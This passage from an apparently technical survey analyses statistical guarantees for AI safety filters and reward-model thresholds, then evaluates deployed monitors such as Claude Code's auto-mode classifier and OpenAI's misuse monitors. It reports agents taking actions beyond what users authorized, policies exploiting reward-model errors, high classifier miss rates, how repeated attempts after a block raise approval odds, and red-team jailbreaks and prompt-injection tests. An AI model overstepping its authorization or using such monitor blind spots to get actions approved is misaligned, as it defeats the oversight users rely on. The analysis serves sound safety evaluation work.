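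The runs were also easier than real use. Each run repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, so most of the evidence was not new. The count of violations ignored the first 500 releases, although Khosravi and Huo themselves argue that an early cluster of errors already breaks the contract.

The paper also tests models that continued to train between batches of questions. With a 30% limit on HEAD-QA, the method released 90.9% of the answers. Of those, 27.2% were wrong, hardly better than the 28.5% without filtering. With limits of 20% and 25%, it released nothing. On math problems with a 40% limit, the share of wrong answers among those released reached 57.7% in the worst run, even after the first 500 releases. The paper does not count this as a violation because the slack covers the excess.

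The guarantee also requires that a threshold that was safe when it passed stay safe, because the standard version never removes a threshold once it has passed. Training the policy against the score could break this condition by raising the scores of wrong answers. In the math test, the most permissive safe threshold became stricter after three of the seven updates. A variant of the method restarts at fixed intervals, which takes about 100 to 400 outputs each time.

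The method also needs a verdict on every output, including those it withholds. With verdicts on only the released outputs, it can keep its current threshold but never relax it, because the additional outputs that a more permissive threshold would release haven't been checked. Checking every output is practical with an automatic answer checker but not with human reviewers.

For expensive checks, Khosravi and Huo offer a version that checks a random fraction of outputs and gives each checked output more weight. In a test that checked one output in ten, the first threshold passed after about 705 outputs instead of 70. The share of answers released fell from 93% to 47%, and runs with a violation rose from 1 in 20 to 6 in 20.

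### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the data, but it bounds only a long-run average. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for predictions such as tomorrow's stock volatility. To apply it to a reward model, let αₜ be the fraction of stored unsafe examples that the current threshold approves. After each output, the system updates it:

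αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the output was unsafe and approved, and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès used a target α of 10% and a step size γ of 0.005. With these values, an unsafe approval lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points, and any other output raises it by 0.05. If αₜ falls below zero, the system rejects everything until αₜ has recovered.

The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T outputs, αₜ has changed by γ × (αT − number of unsafe approvals). It can't fall below −γ, so if it starts at α, the number of unsafe approvals is at most αT + (α + γ)/γ, which is 0.1T + 21 here. This holds even if someone chooses the outputs to defeat the system. Gibbs and Candès's published bound allows the average error rate to differ from the target by up to 181/T, which is looser because it also covers error rates that are too low.

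The long-run bound on the average rate of unsafe approvals allows many of them in a row. After 1,800 outputs without an unsafe approval, αₜ has risen from 10% to 100%, and the system approves everything. It could then approve 223 unsafe outputs in a row before it starts to reject everything. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but they require the error rate to change smoothly with the threshold.

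In Khosravi and Huo's tests, adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit at some point in all 20 runs on four of the five benchmarks with continued training. On three of those four, the final error rate among released answers was only about 1 percentage point above the limit, but on the math problems it was 44%, compared with a limit of 40%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the method was not designed to control errors among released answers.

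As *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains, the updates depend only on whether each prediction was right. Stock price predictions can be checked the next day, but with a reward model, someone has to label every approved output before the next update. People can't label that many outputs for a chatbot that sends millions of responses a day, so random audits are more practical.

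When a system generates its own feedback, the guarantee covers only the errors that the system can recognize. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use this kind of feedback for a simulated car. A learned model estimates how safe an action is, and after the action the filter compares that estimate with a new one from the same model. If the first estimate was too optimistic, the filter becomes quicker to hand control to a backup policy. Their "soft safety guarantee" limits how often the model's later estimate contradicts its earlier one, not how often the car crashes.

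## Reusing old calibration data by reweighting it

A developer who has just trained a new policy usually still has labelled outputs from the base policy. Those labels remain correct because training changes how often a policy produces an output, not whether the output is unsafe. If the developer knows how much more or less often the new policy produces each output than the base policy did, they can reweight the old examples to match the new policy's output distribution.

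### Importance weighting

The weight of a response y to a prompt x is its likelihood ratio:

w(x, y) = π_opt(y | x) / π_base(y | x).

The average loss under the optimized policy then equals a weighted average under the base policy:

E_opt[loss(x, y)] = E_base[w(x, y) × loss(x, y)].

Suppose an unsafe response that passes the threshold has a 1% probability under the base policy and a 10% probability under the optimized one. Its weight is the ratio of the two, 10, and multiplying 1% by 10 gives the correct probability under the optimized policy. Computing the weights requires no new labels, because a language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens.

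The identity requires that prompts come from the same distribution as before and that the base policy give nonzero probability to every response the optimized policy can produce. It concerns exact averages, so it gives no finite-sample guarantee by itself. Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a finite-sample guarantee.

### A calculation with three examples

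Suppose a developer has three unsafe calibration examples.

| Example | Reward score | Probability under the base policy | Probability under the optimized policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4% | 2% | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| C | 8 | 1% | 4% | 4 |

A threshold of 5 approves only C, one of the three examples, so the unweighted estimate of the false-approval rate is 33%. Weighting raises the estimate to 73%, because C has a weight of 4 out of a total of 5.5.

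(Strictly, each weight should compare how common an output is among the *unsafe* outputs of the two policies. That ratio differs from w by a factor that is the same for every example, so it cancels when the developer divides by the total.)

To get a guarantee, the developer also has to count the new output. They add its weight to the weights of all unsafe examples that score at least as high, then divide by the total of all four weights. If the system approves an output only when this figure is at most α, an unsafe output from the optimized policy passes with a probability of at most α.

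Suppose α is 10% and two new outputs both score 9, above all three examples. The first has a weight of 0.5, so its figure is 0.5/6, or about 8%, and the system approves it. The second has a weight of 4, so its figure is 4/9.5, or about 42%, and the system refuses it. With equal weights, as in the ordinary conformal rule, the figure would be 1/4 for both. Weighting makes approval hardest for the outputs that training has made much more common. A developer who wants one threshold for all outputs has to use the largest weight that any new output could have.

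### From one round of feedback to any distribution

Fannjiang and colleagues extended weighted conformal prediction to feedback covariate shift, in which a model's training data influence the inputs it is later used on. Their method can use the same examples for training and calibration, but the weights are then harder to compute. Each example's weight depends on which inputs the designer would have produced if the new example had replaced that one in the training data.

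That can mean retraining the model many times. In one of their protein experiments, with 96 training examples and a grid of 111 possible brightness values, a direct calculation would require training 10,767 models. For ridge regression, a simple linear method, they found a shortcut that requires only 97. A developer with a separate calibration set avoids this retraining and can use the ordinary weights.

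The weights become complicated again if the developer trains, releases, labels and retrains over several rounds, because each policy then depends on earlier outputs. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that a conformal guarantee exists even then, for any joint distribution that has a probability density. The weight of example i is

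(total probability of all orderings in which example i comes last) / (total probability of all orderings).

If the examples are exchangeable, all orderings are equally probable, so every weight is 1/(n + 1). If one base policy produced all the old examples, the formula reduces to the likelihood ratios above, divided by their sum.

In general, nobody can compute the exact formula. Twenty examples and one new output have 21! orderings, or about 5 × 10^19, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 1,600 years. The developer would also have to know what policy each ordering would have led to, which means retraining on the data in different orders.

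Prinster and colleagues therefore approximate the weights using only the last few rounds. They tested this on ten rounds of simulated protein design with a neural network, repeated 500 times. The prediction intervals contained the proteins' true brightness at least as often as intended when the weights used three or four rounds, but not when they used one round or when the data was unweighted. Some of the weighted intervals were infinitely wide, however, which is like a safety filter that refuses everything. They could keep the intervals finite by restricting how far the design procedure moved from its earlier data.

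### Choosing how far a policy may move

*Conformal Policy Control* uses calibration to set this restriction. It starts with a safe policy, whose average loss must already be at most α, and an optimized policy, which the developer may have trained in any way. For a reward model with a fixed threshold, the method could limit the joint unsafe-approval rate.

The method mixes the two policies by clipping the likelihood ratio at a value β:

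π_β(y | x) ∝ min(π_opt(y | x), β × π_safe(y | x)).

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A and B are safe, while C is unsafe but passes the threshold. The safe policy gives them probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the optimized policy gives them 30%, 30% and 40%.

| β | A | B | C (unsafe and approved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
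| 1 | 75% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| No limit | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The lowest β gives the safe policy and the highest gives the optimized one. With a limit of 5%, the best β is 3. Clipping uses only probabilities, not labels, so at β = 3 it also restricts B, even though B is safe.

In practice the developer doesn't know which responses are unsafe and has to find β from labelled examples:

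1. Start with the smallest β, at which the clipped policy equals the safe one.
2. Weight each labelled example by its likelihood ratio between the clipped policy and the policy that produced it.
3. Add an imaginary next output with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, and compute the weighted average loss.
4. If the average is at most α, try the next larger β. At the first failure, stop and use the last β that passed.

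The search starts with cautious values of β and moves to bolder ones because the average loss can rise, fall and rise again as β grows. A search that started at the bold end could stop at a value that passes by luck even though more cautious values fail.

Because of the imaginary output, larger weights require more calibration examples. Weights average about 1 over the safe policy's outputs, so even if none of the n examples is an unsafe approval, n must be at least about (1/α − 1) times the largest weight. With a 1% limit and a largest weight of 5, that is 495 examples instead of the usual 99.

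The system can use rejection sampling to produce outputs from the clipped policy. It draws a response from the optimized policy, keeps it with probability min(1, β × π_safe / π_opt), and otherwise draws again. In the example with β at 3, it always keeps A, keeps B 90% of the time and C 7.5% of the time. It keeps 60% of all draws, so an answer takes about 1.7 draws on average. When β is small, drawing candidates from the safe policy instead can be more efficient.

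Unlike HC-RLHF, which returns a finished policy or nothing, this method can use a policy that would be unsafe by itself. The developer can also change α later without retraining.

### The theorem and its extra term

With exact weights, the expected loss of the clipped policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss. The stability term ε measures how much the chosen β depends on single examples. It is the average relative change in β when the method leaves out one example instead of another. With α at 5% and B at 1, an ε of 1% raises the guaranteed limit to about 6%, and an ε of 10% raises it to 14.5%.

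Clipping helps because a 1% change in β changes each response's probability by at most about 1%. But the theorem doesn't give a value for ε, which can be large if a few heavily weighted examples determine where the search stops. The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it holds only on average, so a particular β can exceed the limit.

The researchers ran a version with approximate weights, which the theorem doesn't cover. This version treats the outputs of several past policies as if they came from one mixture of those policies. It also estimates the rescaling constant from samples and takes the largest weight in a sample as the largest possible one, although a rare output could have a larger weight. If one safe policy produced all the calibration data, the mixture introduces no error, but the other two approximations remain.

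### Three experiments

The first experiment in *Conformal Policy Control* tests a more general form of conformal risk control, for losses that can rise as a threshold becomes stricter. The policy does not change in this experiment. GPT-3.5 had answered medical questions, and a filter removed claims in which the model had little confidence. The loss was the fraction of remaining claims that were false, which can rise with a stricter filter, for example if the filter removes a true claim and keeps a false one.

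The general method starts at the strictest threshold and relaxes it until the average loss, including the usual allowance for the next example, first exceeds α. For limits from 0.5% to 10%, it kept the average share of false claims within the limit. It also retained at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test* and an older conformal method.

The accompanying theorem bounds the expected loss by α + Kε, where K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the threshold. In this experiment the loss jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score, which makes K enormous. The bound is then too loose to be useful, so the evidence for the method here is the measured error.

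In the second experiment, a model chose which records to have labelled next from three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The researchers used an artificial rule to mark some records as off limits, so that avoiding those records conflicted with choosing the most informative ones. The method kept violations at the 20% limit, and in some cases the model ended up more accurate than without the limit.

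The third experiment is the closest to training a language model. A small transformer with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens in a synthetic test that imitates protein design, and after each round the researchers trained it on feedback about its proposals. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the test. The method kept violations near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% slightly improved the best sequences found, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A limit of 60% can be useful when a violation only wastes a test, but results at that limit are little evidence that the method works at the 1% or 0.1% that a safety filter needs.

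### A high-probability version

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, try to improve both the weights and the guarantee. They build a table with one row for each policy that produced an example and one column for each example. Each entry is the probability that the row's policy gives to the column's example. They then apply the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1. The last row gives approximate weights for the candidate policy.

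On small datasets, the Sinkhorn weights can be compared with exact ones for the same sequence of trained policies. On a breast cancer task with 70 examples, the estimated rate of missed cancers was 2.6% with the Sinkhorn weights and 2.4% with the exact ones.

The second addition is a safety margin for choosing among many candidates. The method multiplies each example's contribution to the estimated error by a random number and records the largest fluctuation across all candidates. It repeats this 2,000 times. If δ is 20%, the margin is the 80th percentile of the recorded fluctuations. A candidate passes if its estimated risk plus the margin is at most α. If none passes, the system uses a safe fallback policy. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, the margin takes into account that similar candidates have similar errors.

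The test on language models used SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered them, and a small classifier decided when it should abstain. Guo and colleagues tested 11 checkpoints from one training run, adding 129 labelled answers at each. They aimed to keep wrong answers to at most 10% of the answers given, with a δ of 20%.

In 200 repetitions, the average error stayed below 10% at every checkpoint, and more than 80% of the runs met the limit at each one. But the method produced fewer correct answers than the less cautious methods did.

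*Learn then Test*, which does not reweight the data to account for the change of policy, also stayed within the limit with 512 or 1,024 answers from the initial model. With 4,096, it exceeded the limit at later checkpoints. By the last checkpoint, more than three quarters of its data came from the initial model, so the additional answers gave it a more precise estimate for a policy that differed from the current one.

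The experiment is easier than chatbot training because each answer is one of a few options, which keeps the weights moderate, and because the calibration results never influenced the training. The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning it holds only as the number of examples grows without limit. It assumes a fixed list of candidates, a minimum probability for every possible action, and data-collecting policies that stabilize over time. Guo and colleagues warn against reading it as an unconditional finite-sample guarantee.

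### Why long responses are harder

Token probabilities multiply, so small changes per token compound into very large weights over a long response. If each token of a 500-token response is 1.02 times as probable under the optimized policy, the response has a weight of 1.02^500, or nearly 20,000. Over the 32 tokens of the protein-like sequences, the same change gives a weight of only 1.9. None of the experiments above reweighted responses of hundreds of tokens.

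Suppose one of 1,000 calibration examples has a weight of 20,000 and the others each have a weight of 1. That example carries 95% of the total weight, so its label almost completely determines the estimate. A common measure of the information left is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is 1.1 in this example.

More often, the calibration set contains no response with such a large weight. Weights average 1 under the base policy, so at most one in 20,000 of its outputs can have a weight of 20,000 or more. A sample of 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of including one, even if the optimized policy produces little else. Reweighting cannot recover information about outputs that are missing from the data. Some systems also set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero when they generate text, which leaves the weight undefined for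 responses containing those tokens.

Weighted conformal prediction remains valid in this situation but becomes useless. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and a new output has a weight of 20,000, the figure to compare with α is at least 95%, so the system refuses the output whatever its score. Clipping doesn't avoid the problem either, because with β at 10, rejection sampling keeps such an output only once in 2,000 draws.

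Ignoring the text and comparing only how often each policy reaches each reward score gives moderate weights. But this method assumes that outputs with the same score are as likely to be unsafe as before, which is false if the new policy has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The policy ratio corrects for changes in how the model responds to a given prompt, but not for changes in which prompts users send. If harmful prompts rise from 2% to 20% of the total, each calibration example with a harmful prompt should count ten times as much, but the policy ratio doesn't include this factor. The developer has to measure the change in prompts separately or, as *Conformal Policy Control* recommends, consider recalibrating.

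### When old labels are worth reusing

Reweighting works well for best-of-N with a small N. Best-of-N selects responses by score alone, so a response's weight depends only on its rank among the base policy's responses to the same prompt. If a fraction F of those responses score lower, the weight is about N × F^(N − 1). For best-of-4, the highest-ranked response has a weight of 4 and the median one a weight of 0.5. The developer can estimate F by sampling more responses, without labelling them.

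For best-of-4, 1,000 old labels have an effective sample size of about 440. For best-of-64, it falls to about 31, so labelling a few hundred new outputs is the better choice.

Reweighting can also help a developer screen dozens of similar candidate policies using rough estimates from one labelled set, so that only the most promising policy needs fresh labels.

The case for reweighting is strongest when a policy is dangerous to try at all, such as one that controls a machine or spends money. Chatbot developers rarely face this problem, because people can label a new model's responses before any user sees them. For a retrained chatbot with long answers, fresh labels are usually cheaper and more reliable than reweighted old ones.

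A developer can check whether reweighting is feasible before paying for any labels by computing the effective sample size and the average weight of the old examples. The effective sample size alone can be misleading, because the weights may look nearly equal even if the old data contain none of the optimized policy's typical outputs. The average weight should also be close to 1. If it is far below 1, most of what the optimized policy produces is missing from the old data.

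## Error rates of safety filters in use

Companies that run AI systems use safety filters to check prompts, responses and actions. A filter classifies each input as safe or unsafe. It does the same job as a reward model with a threshold, since anything it doesn't block counts as approved. Its false-approval rate is the fraction of unsafe inputs it misses. Developers often publish the recall instead, the fraction of unsafe inputs it catches, so a recall of 95% means a false-approval rate of 5%.

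The exact binomial bounds also apply to safety filters, because computing them takes only a count of right and wrong verdicts from a fixed system. The examples must still be independent, the labels correct, and future cases of the same kind as the examples. Unlike reward models, filters usually learn from labels or written rules instead of comparisons, so their scores don't contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Some filters answer only yes or no, so a developer can't move their threshold to the tenth-highest unsafe score and has to rewrite their instructions instead.

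### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In its original mode, it asks the user for permission first, while in auto mode a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for individual and team subscribers from August 14. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

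Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks all actions, including shell commands and web requests, except reading, searching, and editing files inside the project. Those edits are exempt because users can review them through version control.

The classifier is a language model given written rules. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case and makes the final decision. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, which might bias the classifier toward approval, or the output of earlier commands, which might contain malicious instructions.

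The table shows the results that Anthropic published in March 2026, with exact 95% intervals added.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages | Interval for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed | 8% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic data-theft attempts | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed | 4.3% to 7.3% |
| 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked | 0.29% to 0.54% |

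The overeager actions are real cases in which Claude went beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorized. The interval for them is based on reading 17% as 9 of 52. Since 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number, the 6.6% may be an average over several runs.

The second stage can only release actions the first stage flagged, so it cannot reduce the number of misses. It cut the number of ordinary actions blocked from about 850 to 40, but it also released about one in nine of the overeager actions the first stage had caught.

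The interval of 8% to 30% accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic used its set of overeager actions, apparently these same 52, to tune the first stage and choose the classifier's input, so they are not an independent test sample. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be more likely to miss.

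When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over. If an agent kept attempting dangerous actions, each with an independent 17% chance of being approved, the classifier would approve at least one of three attempts 43% of the time. Drawing more samples in best-of-N raises the risk in the same way.

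Repetition also makes a false block more likely over a session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and calls this evidence that the filter is useful. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of including a block.

### An independent test with 81% missed

In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code, running in auto mode, 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests named a single job, while others mentioned only "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers that included jobs the user had no right to cancel. A fixed rule determined which items each request covered.

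The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe because they went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions, or 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%, accounting for similarity among actions within the same request). It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, or 20%.

The same agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and also found a modest benefit. The share of tasks ending in harm fell from 19.7% to 14.8% on one benchmark and from 71.6% to 62.7% on another.

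### Comparison with human reviewers

A 17% miss rate might still be an improvement if people miss more. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), so it missed 11% (exact interval 9% to 13%).

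Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other two numbers in the table follow from the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would therefore have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Human review adds little protection when the unsafe commands that the classifier misses are also the hardest for people to spot.

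The interval for auto mode assumes 1,053 independent commands, but Anthropic does not state how many different commands the testers saw. If the commands came from a short list, the classifier judged the same few cases repeatedly and the true uncertainty is larger. The study also gives no figure for how often the classifier needlessly blocked ordinary commands in these sessions.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers may be more careful on real projects. But the testers became less attentive during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

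Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier article. This rate doesn't measure how often users make mistakes, because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is better evidence that they approve out of habit.

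Anthropic also used a model to classify real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% were labeled as containing a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall. People may also use the two modes for different kinds of work.

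### Why the miss rates range from 11% to 81%

Chance cannot account for the gap between 17% and 81%. The two studies differ in which actions they counted, which tasks they used and what they labelled unsafe.

Of the 115 misses that Ji and colleagues counted, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode never sends to the classifier. The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unsafe actions it did check. Counting the unchecked edits as misses therefore explains 11 percentage points of the gap.

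Whether the edits should count is debatable. In the test environment, jobs and stored files existed only as entries in text files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an item, it deleted the item by editing the text file. On an ordinary computing cluster, editing a local list would not cancel anyone's job. But some real projects control their infrastructure through files like these, so the gap in coverage is real for them.

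The choice of tasks probably matters more. Deleting stored files produced 78 of the 115 misses, and without that task the miss rate would be 64%. The benchmark also puts permitted and forbidden items side by side, often with nearly identical names. The classifier may need information about who owns a job to tell them apart, but that information is in the command output, which the classifier never receives. The August study used commands that were obviously dangerous. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's 17%.

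Auto mode's overall miss rate depends on what share of dangerous actions in real use are obvious rather than ambiguous, which none of these tests measures. Auto mode missed 11% of the obvious ones and 81% of the ambiguous ones, so if 80% were obvious and 20% ambiguous, it would miss 25% overall.

Wrong labels explain little of the gap. Claude Opus labelled the actions for Ji and colleagues, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. At that error rate, about 30 of the 253 labels would be wrong. Even if all 30 were safe actions that the study counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%.

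Some of the needless blocks may also arise because Anthropic and the benchmark apply different standards. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should block an action if the agent worked out the target by itself, for example by picking the job whose name best matches "my job". The benchmark counts the same action as safe if the agent picked the right job. Auto mode may therefore have worked as its designers intended when it blocked some of the 22 safe actions.

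The classifier also changed between April and August; for example, it now receives more information about the user's code repository. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks before and after one round of changes, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks before making the changes. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of that set, the new one missed about 8%.

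### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic uses other filters to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, scores every conversation with almost no extra computation. If the score is high enough, a separate language model also examines the conversation, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the language model's.

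In December 2025, the researchers ran the filter on real traffic in a trial deployment. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. An earlier version had refused 0.38%.

The 0.05% is the share of all queries in natural traffic that the filter refused, whether correctly or by mistake. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the filter wrongly refused only one query in 2,000, which is useful to know for a product with many harmless users. But the figure doesn't measure how many harmful queries the filter missed. If one query in 10,000 sought help with a weapon and the filter missed all of them, the refusal rate could still be 0.05%.

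The researchers tested for misses by paying people to attack the system. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They found one strategy that worked for more than five of the questions and none that worked for all eight.

The number of hours measures effort, not an error rate. The figure of one in 198,000 cannot be treated as a general error rate either, because the attempts are not a random sample. Testers learn from their failures, and anyone who finds a working strategy can reuse it. Someone who knows the strategy has a far higher chance of success on the next attempt than one in 198,000.

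The comparison with older systems is also less certain than it looks. Testers found 13 such strategies in about 695,000 attempts against the previous generation of the filter. If both systems were equally weak and all attempts were independent, testers would still have found at most one strategy against the newer system about 15% of the time. Failing to find a strategy is also weak evidence that none exists. Paid testers failed to find one that worked for all the questions against an intermediate version, but experts outside the program succeeded.

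Cunningham and colleagues set the final threshold in the research versions of the filter to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Like the threshold in the email filters of Bista and colleagues, this one limits false alarms but not misses. On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the attack success rate against the best probe alone was about 1.4%.

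### Recall of OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI publishes recall directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, covers a monitor that scans conversations for dangerous help with biology and cybersecurity.

| Share of high-risk cases caught | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Response | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The monitor therefore missed 5.2% of the biology cases and 19.4% of the cybersecurity cases. The overall catch rates are higher than the separate rates for prompts and responses, so they presumably count a case as caught if the monitor flags either one. If the two checks made independent mistakes, both would miss only about 5% of the cybersecurity cases. The actual figure is almost four times that, so checking the prompt as well as the response adds little for cybersecurity.

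OpenAI made the test set difficult on purpose. It combines borderline cases from real traffic, conversations OpenAI's investigators found, and synthetic examples. The miss rate for typical high-risk conversations could be lower, although the set again lacks conversations that nobody discovered.

OpenAI gives no sample size with these figures, so readers cannot compute a confidence interval. A recall of 80.6% could mean 25 cases caught out of 31, or 806 out of 1,000. The true miss rate could plausibly be from 7% to 37% with 31 cases, or from 17% to 22% with 1,000.

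A random sample would contain few violations. OpenAI generated new responses to real conversations and estimated in the same card that about 8.6 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy before any filter acted. At that rate, finding the 299 violations needed for a 1% limit would require labelling about 3.5 million responses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for how often the newer model refuses a fixed set of attack prompts. The model was tested without its production filters, so the intervals do not bound the filters' miss rate.

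### Attackers who adapt

Attackers choose their inputs after seeing how a filter behaves, so those inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration data, and a bound computed from that data does not cover them. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found ways around the GPT-5.6 cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. The institute had more access to the system's internal workings than a real attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the specific weaknesses the institute reported, but the institute expects to find similar ones.

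A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks can also be weaker evidence about a filter than it seems. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents on 72 scenarios in which the agent reads material containing malicious instructions. Each scenario ran ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If all the attempts were independent, the success rate for each model would be at most 0.4%, with 95% confidence. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent results, and the bound would be 4.1%.

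Both bounds apply to the model and the filter together. Without auto mode, the average success rate against the Claude models was 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160, so there were almost no successful attacks for the filter to block. The test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex agent. Attacks on it succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with its automatic reviewer, which suggests the reviewer let through about three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. All these attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model and were not adapted to any of the systems tested.

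The GPT-6 Astra card uses a measure better suited to adaptive attacks, but again only for the model without its filters. Automated attackers adjust to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. This measure shows how quickly protection falls as the number of attempts grows, which a single miss rate does not.

### Published bounds on misses

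Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a finite-sample bound for any of the filter miss rates above. Ji and colleagues compute their interval by resampling their data, so it is approximate.

If the 52 overeager actions were a random sample, Anthropic could state with 95% confidence that auto mode misses at most 28% of such actions. If the observed miss rate stayed at 17%, lowering that bound to 20% would take about 500 actions. Anthropic says the set is so small because each action requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and label it. It plans to keep expanding the set.
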